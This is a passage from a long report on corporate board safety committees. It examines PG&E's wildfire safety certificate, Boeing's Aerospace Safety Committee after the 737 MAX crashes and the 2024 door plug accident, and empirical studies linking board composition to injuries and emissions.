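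PG&E also had to accept an independent safety monitor after the federal monitor left in January 2022. In 2019 it had hired its own safety adviser, Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board. But Hart reported to the chief executive, according to a press release carried by talent4boards. The new monitor, Filsinger Energy Partners, reports to the CPUC, so the regulator will know about its findings even if the board ignores them.

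The last condition was a six-step enforcement process. In the first step, PG&E has to report more often and follow a plan to correct its failings. Later steps include another outside monitor, a restructuring officer and a court-appointed receiver. In the final step, the CPUC can take away PG&E's license. According to the CPUC, losing the safety certificate is enough to send PG&E straight to the third step. This would be a more serious threat if the certificate were harder to keep.

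William Alsup, the judge overseeing PG&E's probation, criticized the company on the day the CPUC approved its bankruptcy plan. Insurance Journal's *California Approves PG&E Bankruptcy Plan With Oversight, Safety Conditions* (2020) reports that he faulted PG&E for resisting stricter safety measures and said that if any corporation "deserved to go to prison" it was PG&E.

### Fires under a valid certificate

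State investigators attributed the first four of these fires to PG&E's equipment. The fifth started near lines owned by Southern California Edison.

| Fire | Start | Deaths | Acres (approx.) | Utility's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | November 2018 | 85 | 153,000 | Law not yet passed |
| Kincade | October 2019 | 0 | 78,000 | Issued two months earlier |
| Zogg | September 2020 | 4 | 56,000 | Valid while renewal was pending |
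| Dixie | July 2021 | 1 | 963,000 | Issued six months earlier |
| Eaton | January 2025 | 19 | 14,000 | Renewed the month before |

The Kincade Fire started when a cable broke on a transmission tower. PG&E had shut off the local lines nearby because of high winds but kept the transmission line running. In both the Zogg and Dixie fires, a tree hit a line.

Blaming the 2020 board for Zogg would be unfair, because most of its members had been in office for less than three months. By the time of the Dixie Fire, they had served for a year and received a clear warning. In April 2021 the CPUC put PG&E into the first step of the enforcement process because of its tree clearing. Less than 5 percent of the extra clearing PG&E did in 2020 was on the 20 lines that the company itself ranked as most dangerous.

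A safety committee should be able to catch this kind of mistake. A director can ask what share of the work is being done where the risk is highest without knowing about trees or transformers. Yet the CPUC had to act after PG&E was found to have put its crews in the wrong places. Three months earlier, in January, another part of the state government had renewed the company's certificate, confirming that it had a proper committee.

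When PG&E's five-year probation ended in January 2022, Alsup counted at least 31 wildfires that the company had started during that period, killing 113 people and burning nearly 1.5 million acres. A court, a monitor and several versions of the board's safety committee had overseen PG&E for some or all of that time.

### What reduced the number of fires

PG&E's record has improved since the Dixie Fire, and the most likely reasons are technical. In 2021 it began adjusting equipment so that a line switches off within a tenth of a second if a branch or other object touches it. According to PG&E's own figures, ignitions on these lines in high-risk areas in 2022 were 68 percent below the average for 2018 to 2020. The weather differed from year to year, but a drop that large is hard to explain by weather alone. Acres burned are a worse measure, because a single ignition on a windy day can burn a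 huge area.

Preventing fires has meant more power cuts for PG&E's customers. In late October 2019 the company cut off more than 900,000 homes and businesses during a windstorm. It has also been replacing bare wires with insulated ones and burying lines. Burying a line costs roughly $3 million a mile. In 2023 the CPUC allowed PG&E to bury 1,230 miles by the end of 2026, considerably fewer than it had asked for, and to insulate another 778.

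The board had a part in this, since it approves the largest investments and its committee oversees the shutoffs. But PG&E had gone bankrupt over fires and pleaded guilty to killing people, so it had strong reasons to prevent more fires whoever was on its board. The CPUC decides how much of the work customers will pay for. PG&E introduced the fast switches in late July 2021, about two weeks after its equipment started the Dixie Fire, which became the largest single fire in California's recorded history.

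The committee's recommendations would be better evidence of its influence. PG&E's quarterly filings must list them and describe what management did about them (PG&E, 2023). A reader could check whether the committee ever asked for something managers had not already planned. The minutes would be more useful, because they might record disagreements. In December 2019 the Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, protested that a PG&E filing had left out the minutes.

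The CPUC closed its investigation of PG&E's safety culture in May 2023, almost eight years after opening it. CPUC staff continued to track 13 of NorthStar's recommendations after that, according to PG&E.

### Southern California Edison and the Eaton Fire

PG&E had such a bad history that its fires might be weak evidence of how well the law works. Southern California Edison is a fairer test because it had not been through a criminal conviction or a recent bankruptcy.

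The state renewed Edison's certificate in December 2024. On January 7, 2025, the Eaton Fire broke out near Edison's transmission lines and burned much of Altadena, outside Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. Edison's chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, told investors in July that the company knew of no evidence for another source and that its equipment "could have been associated with the ignition" (transcript in MarketBeat, 2025). Electricity may have jumped to an old line that Edison stopped using in 1971 but never took down.

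Pizarro also said he was confident that Edison could show it had acted as a reasonable utility would. Because of the certificate, anyone who disagrees must first raise serious doubt, and even if they succeed, the amount Edison's shareholders must repay is normally limited.

Edison's committee may still have prevented other fires, which nobody can count. But the certificate gave the people of Altadena very little information about the power lines above them.

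San Diego Gas & Electric, the state's third big utility, began its best-known safety improvements without a board safety committee. After its equipment started deadly fires in 2007, it built a network of weather stations and began shutting off power in high winds. It has not caused a comparable disaster since, though its territory is much smaller than PG&E's. When PG&E's board surveyed other companies in 2011, it found that neither San Diego's parent company nor Edison's had a board committee for safety or anything similar, according to NorthStar Consulting Group.

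The Eaton Fire led the legislature to change the law again. Senate Bill 254, signed in September 2025, added $18 billion to the state's protection against wildfire claims. Lawmakers did this because they expected Edison to need it, von Kaenel (2025) reports in *Southern California Edison to tap state wildfire fund for Eaton Fire costs*. They also ordered a study, due by April 2026, of other ways to pay for such disasters.

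The rules for the certificate changed less. The state now calls it a "certificate" instead of a "safety certification", which is less misleading. A utility no longer has to be "in good standing", a condition that still appears in Energy Safety's *Draft Safety Certification Guidelines* (2024). But a utility could always meet that condition by agreeing to carry out the findings of its safety culture assessment, which it still has to do. The requirement for a board safety committee is worded as it was in 2019 and still doesn't define "relevant safety experience".

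## Boeing: the safety committee formed after the 737 MAX crashes

California required its utilities to show that they had a board safety committee, but Boeing created one itself in 2019, after two 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers at a Boeing factory had not put back the bolts holding it in place. The committee's charter covered manufacturing as well as design, so, unlike BP with its refinery monitor, Boeing had included the dangerous part of its business in its board's safety work.

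### Two crashes and a board without a safety committee

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both times, a single faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The plane did not carry passengers again for 20 months, until Boeing had made significant improvements to its software and training, according to a report in Carrier Management, a trade publication for insurers.

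Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware after obtaining minutes and emails under a state law that lets shareholders inspect company records. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery summarized their allegations. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety. They said the audit committee reviewed risks but did not deal specifically with safety, the full board had no regular safety item on its agenda, and managers decided when to tell directors about a safety problem. They also alleged that the board waited more than three weeks after the Lion Air crash to hold an optional call about it.

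The board had members who knew aviation. Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, and the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had trained as an aerospace engineer. Either could have asked how many sensors MCAS relied on, but they had few occasions to ask because the board never scheduled a discussion of safety.

### From ice cream to airliners

Zurn's ruling drew on *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a June 2019 Delaware Supreme Court decision about Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in early 2015. Three people died. Blue Bell had to recall all its products, shut down production at all its plants and lay off more than a third of its workers, according to *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

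Contamination is the central risk for a company that makes only food, yet Blue Bell's board had no written procedure for overseeing food safety. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019), the board's minutes from before the outbreak did not mention the subject, although the company's facilities had allegedly tested positive for listeria since 2013.

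The directors argued that they did not need their own monitoring because government inspectors regularly visited the plants. The court rejected this argument because a company can follow the regulator's rules while its directors know nothing about the hazard. Leo Strine, who had written the Massey opinion and was now Delaware's chief justice, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a monitoring system at board level. The court let the shareholder's oversight claim go ahead.

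Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Jones Day wrote in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) that the decision was not a "sea change". But Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, in *Boeing* (2021), counted the Boeing ruling among several recent cases in which the Court of Chancery had found that independent directors might be personally liable after a "corporate trauma". Both descriptions seem fair, because the legal test was unchanged but shareholders now knew to look for board minutes that never mentioned the company's main hazard.

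Zurn allowed the claim against Boeing's directors to proceed on two grounds. One was that they had no system for monitoring airplane safety. The other was that they had treated the Lion Air crash as a publicity and legal problem without investigating whether the plane was safe.

### What the ruling encourages and what it doesn't prove

The law firm Weil Gotshal advised directors to oversee "mission critical" safety risks at board or committee level and to document that oversight in a form the company can give to shareholders who demand its records (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021).

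This gives directors a good reason to put safety on the agenda. But it rewards a committee that meets and keeps minutes, whether or not it learns anything important. Massey's board had such a committee, so its shareholders would probably have had to prove that the directors ignored warnings in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that no system existed. A board can therefore protect itself against the simplest kind of oversight claim without making its products safer.

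The ruling also did not decide the facts. At that stage a judge assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in their favor. Zurn heard no witnesses and did not find that any director had acted in bad faith. The case settled two months later, so the directors' account was never tested at trial. The ruling does give an unusually detailed account of how the board worked, based on the board's own papers.

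### The Aerospace Safety Committee

Boeing had formed its committee before the ruling. The board approved it in August 2019, five months after the second crash, according to AVweb's *Boeing Forms New Safety Committee*. Boeing's September announcement (Boeing, 2019) described it as permanent. A temporary committee of directors had reviewed how the company designed and built airplanes, and the board passed that committee's recommendations on to Muilenburg. Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing Names New Safety Panel* (2019) reported that the board also added safety experience to the qualities it would look for in new directors.

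The committee's chairman was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He had served on nuclear submarines and knew about operating dangerous machinery under strict rules. But he had also been a Boeing director since 2009, throughout the development of the 737 MAX, and was one of the directors the shareholders sued, so he had less reason than a newcomer to ask what the old board had missed.

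New directors brought more independence. John Richardson, who joined in 2019, had run the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, as Admiral Bowman of the Baker Panel had before him. In 2021 the board added Stayce Harris, an Air Force general and former airline pilot, and David Joyce, who had led General Electric's jet engine business. Their experience was much more relevant than what California accepted from some of PG&E's directors. However, none of the three had run a factory that assembles airliners.

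Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) required at least three members, all independent and, "to the extent possible", with knowledge of fields such as aviation, engineering or manufacturing. Members were responsible for overseeing design, production, maintenance, pilot training and dealings with regulators. They could consult any employee and hire outside experts at Boeing's expense.

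The committee's directors got their regular information from management. The chief engineer and the chief aerospace safety officer had to ensure that every meeting included an update on significant safety issues. This fixed the problem of a board that never discussed safety, but the two executives still judged which issues were significant. The committee had no independent monitor. It also had no staff of its own at the factories, whereas GPU Nuclear's committee had its own staff at the reactors.

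Prosecutors gave Boeing some credit for forming the committee. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the flight-control software MCAS. The Department of Justice (2021) agreed to put off prosecuting Boeing, and the agreement lists the new board committee among the company's remedial measures. The committee was then little more than a year old, too new for anyone to know whether it worked.

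### The settlement

The shareholders and directors announced their settlement in November 2021, and Zurn approved it the following February. Insurers for current and former directors would pay $237.5 million to Boeing, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by one of the shareholders' law firms, calls it the largest settlement of its type in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Because insurers paid, the settlement was a weaker warning to directors than it would have been if they had paid that amount themselves.

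As at Massey in 2008, the shareholders also obtained changes to the board's safety work. Boeing agreed to the following:

- It would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or overseeing product safety, within a year.
- At least three directors would always have knowledge or experience of this kind.
- Its bylaws would require different people to serve as chief executive and board chair.
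- The chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer would have to report to the safety committee.
- It would publish information about its safety programs.
- It would appoint an ombudsperson, a neutral person to whom certain employees could take their concerns, for five years.

Separating the jobs of chair and chief executive matters because someone who holds both can influence which safety problems the board discusses. Muilenburg held both when the two planes crashed.

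The ombudsperson was the most original item, because the role gave directors a source of information other than senior managers. Under the terms reproduced in Ombuds Blog (2021), the ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer but meets the committee in private at least once a year. If managers are mishandling a problem, the ombudsperson can go straight to the committee at any time. Boeing must consult the committee before appointing or removing an ombudsperson, who must keep employees' names confidential if the employees ask.

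But only some Boeing employees could use this channel. Lieff Cabraser describes it as open to "Boeing employees", but the terms limit it to "Unit Members", the employees who do certification and inspection work on the FAA's behalf under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program. Boeing pays them to make decisions that can delay its planes, and giving them an ombudsperson addresses one of the worries raised by the 737 MAX. Other employees, such as a mechanic who saw colleagues skipping paperwork, would have had to report their concerns elsewhere.

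### The missing bolts

Boeing's next major safety failure began with skipped paperwork. Some 737 MAX planes have an opening for an extra emergency exit, which airlines that install fewer seats fill with a panel called a door plug. On January 5, 2024, a plug tore away from an Alaska Airlines plane about 15,000 feet above Oregon. Boeing had delivered the plane about two months earlier. Eight people had minor injuries. The accident could easily have been fatal if the two seats next to the hole had been occupied.

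The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, published its final report in 2025. Four bolts should have kept the door plug from sliding upward off its fittings. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's crew could repair damaged rivets nearby. Boeing required workers to record the removal of any part, and that record would have led to an inspection after the part was reinstalled. Because nobody recorded the removal, no one checked for the bolts. The only member of the factory's door team with experience opening a plug was away.

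The NTSB found that Boeing had failed to give its workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the rules for removing parts. It also criticized the FAA, whose audits had not got Boeing to fix repeated and systemic violations of those rules.

The NTSB also found that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate in the two years before the accident and had not identified and reduced risks in advance. Such a system is a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. This finding bears more directly on the board because the committee's 2021 charter specifically made it responsible for overseeing the system's performance. Either the directors knew the system was inadequate and accepted it, or they had not discovered the problem.

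### The expert panel

A separate review had started before the accident. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to convene outside experts to examine how companies that certify part of their own work manage safety. The panel began in March 2023, and its report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024. The report drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews, so it is better evidence about the whole company than a single accident is.

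The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but they were complicated and kept changing, and the structure did not make clear to all employees what their role was. People at every level lacked awareness of the company's safety metrics and had trouble telling them apart. If senior managers didn't understand the metrics, the directors they briefed can't have found them easy to use.

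Boeing had changed who managed unit members, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish them through pay and through the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Some interviewees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect people who spoke up.

The panel was not asked to investigate any particular accident, and it did not investigate the door plug. Its members wrote that serious quality problems made public during their work had added to their concerns. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* lists 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The FAA accepted every recommendation that September, including 44 for Boeing alone, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the agency's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

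### Whether factory warnings reached the committee

Boeing has not published the committee's minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members knew that workers were removing parts without records. Audits had repeatedly found the problem, and even a director without technical knowledge could have asked for a list of violations that recurred after managers reported them fixed.

At least one warning from the factory had reached the board before the committee existed. In February 2019, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Renton, wrote to the directors about tired workers and production running out of sequence. He had earlier urged the head of the 737 program to stop the line. The new committee should have made it unnecessary for employees to write to the directors themselves.

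Unlike the 2021 version, Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2024) mentions the quality management system, the ombudsperson and Speak Up, an internal portal where employees report concerns. It also requires the committee to review, at least twice a year, FAA airworthiness directives, which order repairs or inspections of planes already in service. The heads of Boeing's quality and manufacturing councils can speak to the committee in private sessions.

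Boeing could have made some of these changes before the door plug accident, and the committee may have discussed quality without a written duty to do so. But the earlier charter let the committee fulfill its written duties without ever hearing privately from the people in charge of factory quality.

Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) still leaves a gap in the directors' oversight of the Speak Up portal. It has them review the portal's "submissions process" at least twice a year, so they could learn how many days it takes to close a report without reading one about missing paperwork at Renton. In early 2024, Boeing said that reports to the portal had risen more than fivefold from a year before. Employees may have come to trust it more, or the accident may have persuaded them to report things they had kept to themselves. Either way, the earlier totals would have given directors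 a poor idea of conditions in the factory.

The ombudsperson does not seem to have solved the problem for unit members either. The position was due to be in place by late 2022. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX that the unit member believed did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The ombudsperson was supposed to hear about such pressure, but the public doesn't know whether the unit member reported it or whether the committee learned of it.

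According to *David Joyce*, a profile compiled by the investment website Fintool, Boeing's safety committee met 12 times in 2024, one fewer than the audit committee. The safety committee's chair also joined the board chair at every meeting in an expanded round of talks with shareholders after the accident. Transocean's safety committee, by contrast, met once in the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. But meeting often after an accident is weak evidence of how much the directors knew before it.

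### The argument that the committee had too little time

Boeing's defenders can argue that no committee could have repaired the company in just over four years, from September 2019 to January 2024. The 737 MAX was grounded for much of the first part of that period. The pandemic then nearly stopped air travel, and Boeing lost experienced workers when it cut thousands of jobs. The expert panel itself quoted the psychologist James Reason, who wrote that a safety culture develops through practical measures that people keep up for years and does not spring up "ready-made from a near death experience".

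This is a good reason not to expect mechanics and managers to trust each other by 2024, but a much weaker excuse for the parts records. A board doesn't have to change a company's culture before it asks to see recurring audit findings or orders managers to stop a job until workers have the right training. The committee could have done either in its first year.

Boeing made bigger changes after the door plug accident. In March 2024 it announced that its chief executive, David Calhoun, who had been on the board since 2009, would leave and that Kellner, by then the board's chairman, would not stand for re-election. Kelly Ortberg, an engineer who had run the aerospace supplier Rockwell Collins, replaced Calhoun in August. Boeing also tied 60 percent of the annual bonus score in its commercial airplane business to safety and quality. In December 2025 it bought Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that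 had made the fuselage with the damaged rivets.

Several of these were major decisions for the board. The safety committee may have argued for them, since its charter lets it advise on executives' performance reviews. But airlines, regulators and investors were demanding change at the same time. Boeing's 2025 settlement with prosecutors also required it to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality and to hire an independent compliance consultant. The money for BP's refinery and Massey's mines also came from agreements with the government.

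The board's membership has also kept changing. Boeing's *Corporate Governance* page lists directors including Richardson and Bradley Tilden, who used to run the parent company of Alaska Airlines. Tilden joined after the accident and can speak for the airlines that depend on Boeing's work, though his experience is as a customer rather than a manufacturer.

The best evidence of improvement comes from the factory. In January 2024 the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 737 MAX planes a month. Boeing then failed 33 of the 89 checks in an FAA audit of the plane's production, according to press reports. Boeing and the FAA agreed to track six measures, including workers' proficiency, parts shortages, hours spent on rework and jobs left unfinished when a plane leaves the factory. These are leading indicators, and they are much closer to the cause of the door plug accident than a count of crashes would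 be.

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its own new planes, on alternate weeks. In October it raised the monthly production limit to 42, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. The FAA would probably not have done either if the factory had looked as it did in early 2024. However, the limit made Boeing's income depend on satisfying inspectors who could see the work for themselves, which gave managers a stronger reason to fix production than any power the committee had used in public.

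## What studies across many companies show

Nobody can say how much Boeing's safety committee contributed to the factory's improvement, because so much else changed after the door plug accident. The same problem arises at BP and PG&E.

Few studies have compared many companies with and without a safety expert or committee, and most of those studies measure something other than major accidents.

### Misleading comparisons

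Accidents tend to become less frequent after a very bad year even if nobody does anything. Suppose a company averages 30 chemical releases a year, and bad luck pushes the total to 42. The board then appoints a safety director. If the underlying risk stays the same, the best guess for the next year is 30, and the director will seem to have prevented 12 releases. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To correct for it, researchers need to compare the company with similar ones that also had a bad year but did not appoint a safety director.

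Companies with safety committees also differ from those without. Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues (2021), in *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety*, note that companies in high-risk industries such as mining and oil are more likely to have a committee. A simple count could therefore find more deaths at companies with committees, even if every committee saved lives. A count could also make committees look more effective than they are, since companies that already take safety seriously may be quicker to set one up.

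In *Exploring the relationships between corporate governance and safety* (2023), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, Corbett, Clarke and Lekka examined ten major failures, including Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX crashes. They found eight recurring problems, among them conflicts of interest, poor understanding of risk and a refusal to hear bad news. But they had no comparison group of safe companies, and they suspected that many organizations have the same problems but haven't been investigated. If so, these problems can't by themselves explain why some companies have disasters and others don't.

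### Major accidents are too rare

Even a fair comparison would need a great many companies. In a hypothetical ten-year study, researchers follow 100 companies with a safety director and 100 without one. Each company without a director has a 1 percent chance of a major accident every year, and a director halves that chance. The researchers should expect 10 accidents in the group without directors and 5 in the group with them.

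The counts will also vary by chance. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is the square root of 10 plus 5, or about 3.9. The expected difference of 5 accidents is only about 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. This study would miss the benefit about three times in four, and about one time in eight the companies with safety directors would have at least as many accidents as the others.

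The researchers would need about 470 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. They would need ten times as many if major accidents were ten times rarer. Even if safety directors halved the risk of an explosion, which would be extremely valuable, a study of 200 companies over a decade would probably find no significant effect.

### Injuries, releases and fines

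Because disasters are rare, researchers count more frequent events, such as injuries, toxic releases and fines. A large company has enough injuries each year for researchers to detect a 10 percent change, and American regulators collect data on individual sites.

However, fewer injuries under a certain kind of board don't necessarily mean a lower risk of explosions, as BP and Massey showed. Managers can also lower the reported injury rate by discouraging workers from reporting injuries, especially if their own bonuses depend on that rate.

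Fines and violations are a closer measure of process safety when they concern equipment such as relief valves, but they also depend on how often inspectors visit and how strict they are. Figures on toxic releases cover the relevant substances, but they include routine, permitted emissions. A refinery can cut its yearly total by installing better filters without making a sudden leak less likely.

Tier 1 and Tier 2 process safety events would be a better measure. Large oil companies have enough of them that a study of a few dozen companies could probably detect a fairly modest improvement. But the reporting standard leaves out mines, utilities and aircraft makers.

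### Reviews of boards and workplace safety

Ebbevi and colleagues searched for research on boards and occupational health and safety up to May 2017. They wanted to compare the boards of companies with healthy employees with those of other companies, and to find out how boards affect safety. They dropped both aims because none of their sources made that comparison or studied how boards affect safety.

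The review included 49 sources, of which 28 contained empirical data and 16 only gave advice. None showed how much any board activity affected safety. Only eight discussed what directors know about safety, although this is central to the case for appointing a safety director. The review did not grade its sources by quality, and they include pamphlets and textbooks as well as research.

In a 2016 thesis, Murphy examined whether board health and safety committees make a difference. Ebbevi and colleagues report that Murphy found no conclusive evidence that they do, although 90 percent of committee members were convinced that their committees strongly improved safety. This is a good reason to distrust studies that ask directors how useful they are. Murphy also found no evidence that committee members had formal safety qualifications, and argued that companies would never accept a similar lack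 of qualifications on a finance committee.

The share of large organizations directing safety from board level rose from 58 percent in 2001 to 79 percent in 2005, according to surveys reported in *Health and safety responsibilities of company directors and management board members*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. More organizations said they were following official guidance, but the surveys didn't measure whether accidents fell as a result.

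HSE also published *Case studies that identify and exemplify boards of directors who provide leadership*, which gives 34 examples of boards that led well on safety, to persuade other business leaders of the benefits. Directors may get useful ideas from these examples, but HSE chose them because they were good, so they are biased in the opposite direction from a collection of disasters. HSE's *Director leadership behaviour research* examined whether board decisions lead to real improvements on the shop floor, which is a better question. It used interviews with directors, safety managers and workers in 30 organizations. Interviews can reveal that a board's new policy never reached the workers, but they can't measure a policy's effect on accidents.

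Newer reviews have not found much more. Corbett and colleagues screened 67 papers published from 2016 on. Seven contained relevant material, but none directly showed whether good corporate governance leads to good safety performance. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) deals with senior managers, who have far more daily influence over safety than non-executive directors do. The foundation calls for more robust studies even on managers.

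Hospitals offer somewhat better evidence, because harm to patients is common enough that researchers can compare hospitals. Corbett and colleagues summarize a 2013 review by Millar and others, which found that boards of high-performing hospitals were more likely to prioritize patient safety and set measurable goals for it. Some studies also suggested that directors with relevant expertise are valuable. But most of the research looked at American hospitals at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that well-run hospitals find it easier to recruit good directors.

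### Independent directors and injuries

A rule change can give researchers a fairer comparison, because it forces some companies to change their boards whether or not they have had an accident. In 2003 the two main American stock exchanges began requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Many companies already had such a majority, so they could serve as a comparison group.

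Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang used this change to study workplace injuries from 1996 to 2008. Their sample had 377 parent companies, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. The new rules affected 88 of them, which controlled nearly 1,600 sites. They measured how injury rates changed at these sites and subtracted the change at the other companies over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups, such as safer machinery or a recession.

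*How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that injury and illness rates at companies that had to switch to an independent board fell by 9 percent of the average rate, compared with other companies. The chance that a site violated federal safety standards fell by 17 percent of its average. The affected companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to include safety goals in the chief executive's pay.

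However, *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a 2022 accounting conference paper that also used the American governance reforms of the early 2000s, found that injuries rose at companies that switched to independent boards. These companies became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. A possible explanation discussed in the paper is that outside directors may care more about short-term profits.

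Guo and Wang give more detail about their sample and the size of the effect, but two similar studies with opposite results are weak evidence that independent directors make workplaces safer. The studies agree about pay. Injuries fell where boards added safety goals to pay and rose where boards dropped them. This suggests that a board's decisions about incentives may matter more than how many of its members are independent. It could also mean that safety bonuses lead executives to report fewer of the injuries that occur.

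Neither study tested safety expertise, so the independent directors they counted may have had none. Guo and Wang think independent directors improve safety because they worry about their reputations and their chances of re-election. In their data, the gains were larger at companies with more media coverage and more risk of labor lawsuits, and occurred mainly where long-term shareholders who favored good treatment of employees owned a large share. If they are right, a board may need pressure from shareholders and the press before it spends more on safety. Massey's directors were also mostly independent, and most shareholders kept voting for them.

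SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders phase 1 report* examined companies in Australia's index of 200 large listed firms. Companies with better safety outcomes tended to have a higher share of independent directors, a board committee on corporate social responsibility, and executive pay that took safety into account. These are only associations, and a social responsibility committee may spend much of its time on charity, climate policy or diversity rather than safety.

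The people on a board may also affect what it asks to see. Researchers at the Mendoza School of Business linked more women on boards to better workplace safety in later years, and found a similar result for directors from racial and ethnic minorities. One of the researchers, Son, thinks boards with more women are more likely to ask managers for safety reports. Asking for them would be useful and doesn't require an engineering degree, but a report on injuries won't reveal hazards such as a corroded pipe.

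### Money and pressure for profits

Budgets affect injuries regardless of who sits on the board. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* used injury data from individual American sites and found more injuries where companies had more debt. Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure.

Pressure from investors can also affect safety. ISHN's *Study*, a trade magazine article on managers who compromise safety to meet earnings expectations, reports a 10 to 15 percent increase in injuries. This is at least as large as the improvement Guo and Wang found from independent boards.

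Researchers who don't account for a company's finances can credit a new committee with safety improvements that came from a good financial year. But the board also approves the budget and decides which profit targets to reward, so a safety director who gets a maintenance cut reversed may do more for safety than one who spends years improving the format of the monthly report.

### Environmental experts and pollution

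Pollution studies come closer to testing whether a director's expertise matters. In *Board Expertise, Networked Boards and Environmental Performance*, Homroy and Slechten (2016) examined 274 large British companies between 2006 and 2014. Greenhouse gas emissions were 0.16 standard deviations lower when a company had a non-executive director with environmental experience, and 0.19 lower when such a director sat on a board committee for environmental issues.

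Cleaner companies may attract environmental experts, so Homroy and Slechten also looked at how many experts were available to serve as directors in each industry. More candidates should make it easier for a company to appoint one but should not directly change its emissions. This is a sensible way to separate cause from effect, but an industry under heavy environmental pressure might both train more experts and cut its emissions for other reasons.

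The study defined expertise broadly. A director qualified if he or she had held a job with a word such as "environment" or "pollution" in its description, sat on an environmental committee, or won an environmental award. One independent director of the power company Drax counted because he had been on another company's sustainability committee. A similar test for safety would have counted PG&E's more doubtful experts too. If many of the directors counted as experts knew little, the real effect of expertise could be larger than the study found.

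Greenhouse gas emissions are also easier for a board to oversee than the risk of an explosion. A power company knows roughly how much carbon dioxide it emits, and a director can argue for a cleaner fuel without uncovering anything managers have hidden. The study supports the idea that a knowledgeable director can influence major investments, but not that one can find safety defects in a plant.

*Can environmental governance lower toxic emissions?* used a measure closer to industrial safety, the toxic releases that American companies must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. It covered heavily polluting companies in the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2011 and matched those with similar characteristics. Companies with an environmental board committee tended to have lower emissions, as did those that paid executives for environmental results. But researchers can match companies only on characteristics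 they can measure, and a company's attitude toward pollution is hard to measure.

Research on 600 American companies from 2010 to 2015, described in Smith School of Business' *Green Savvy Board Members*, suggests that directors' environmental expertise matters less than good governance in general. A one-standard-deviation improvement in overall board governance was associated with an environmental score 16.4 percent higher, compared with 11.2 percent for environmental expertise. The scores combine emissions with things like new products, so a company could improve its score without reducing any danger to its neighbors.

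Appointing a manager may help as much as appointing a director. *An Empirical Evaluation*, which studied American factories from 2000 to 2020, found that appointing a chief sustainability officer can lead to a 20 percent reduction in toxic releases. The officer works at the company full-time and can follow up on decisions every week. But companies often appoint one as part of a wider environmental program, so some of the reduction may have come from the rest of the program.

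### Accounting experts and bank risk officers

Boards have been appointing financial experts for longer than safety experts. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American listed companies have had to disclose whether their audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts, includes a financial expert and, if not, why not. False accounts are common enough for researchers to study.

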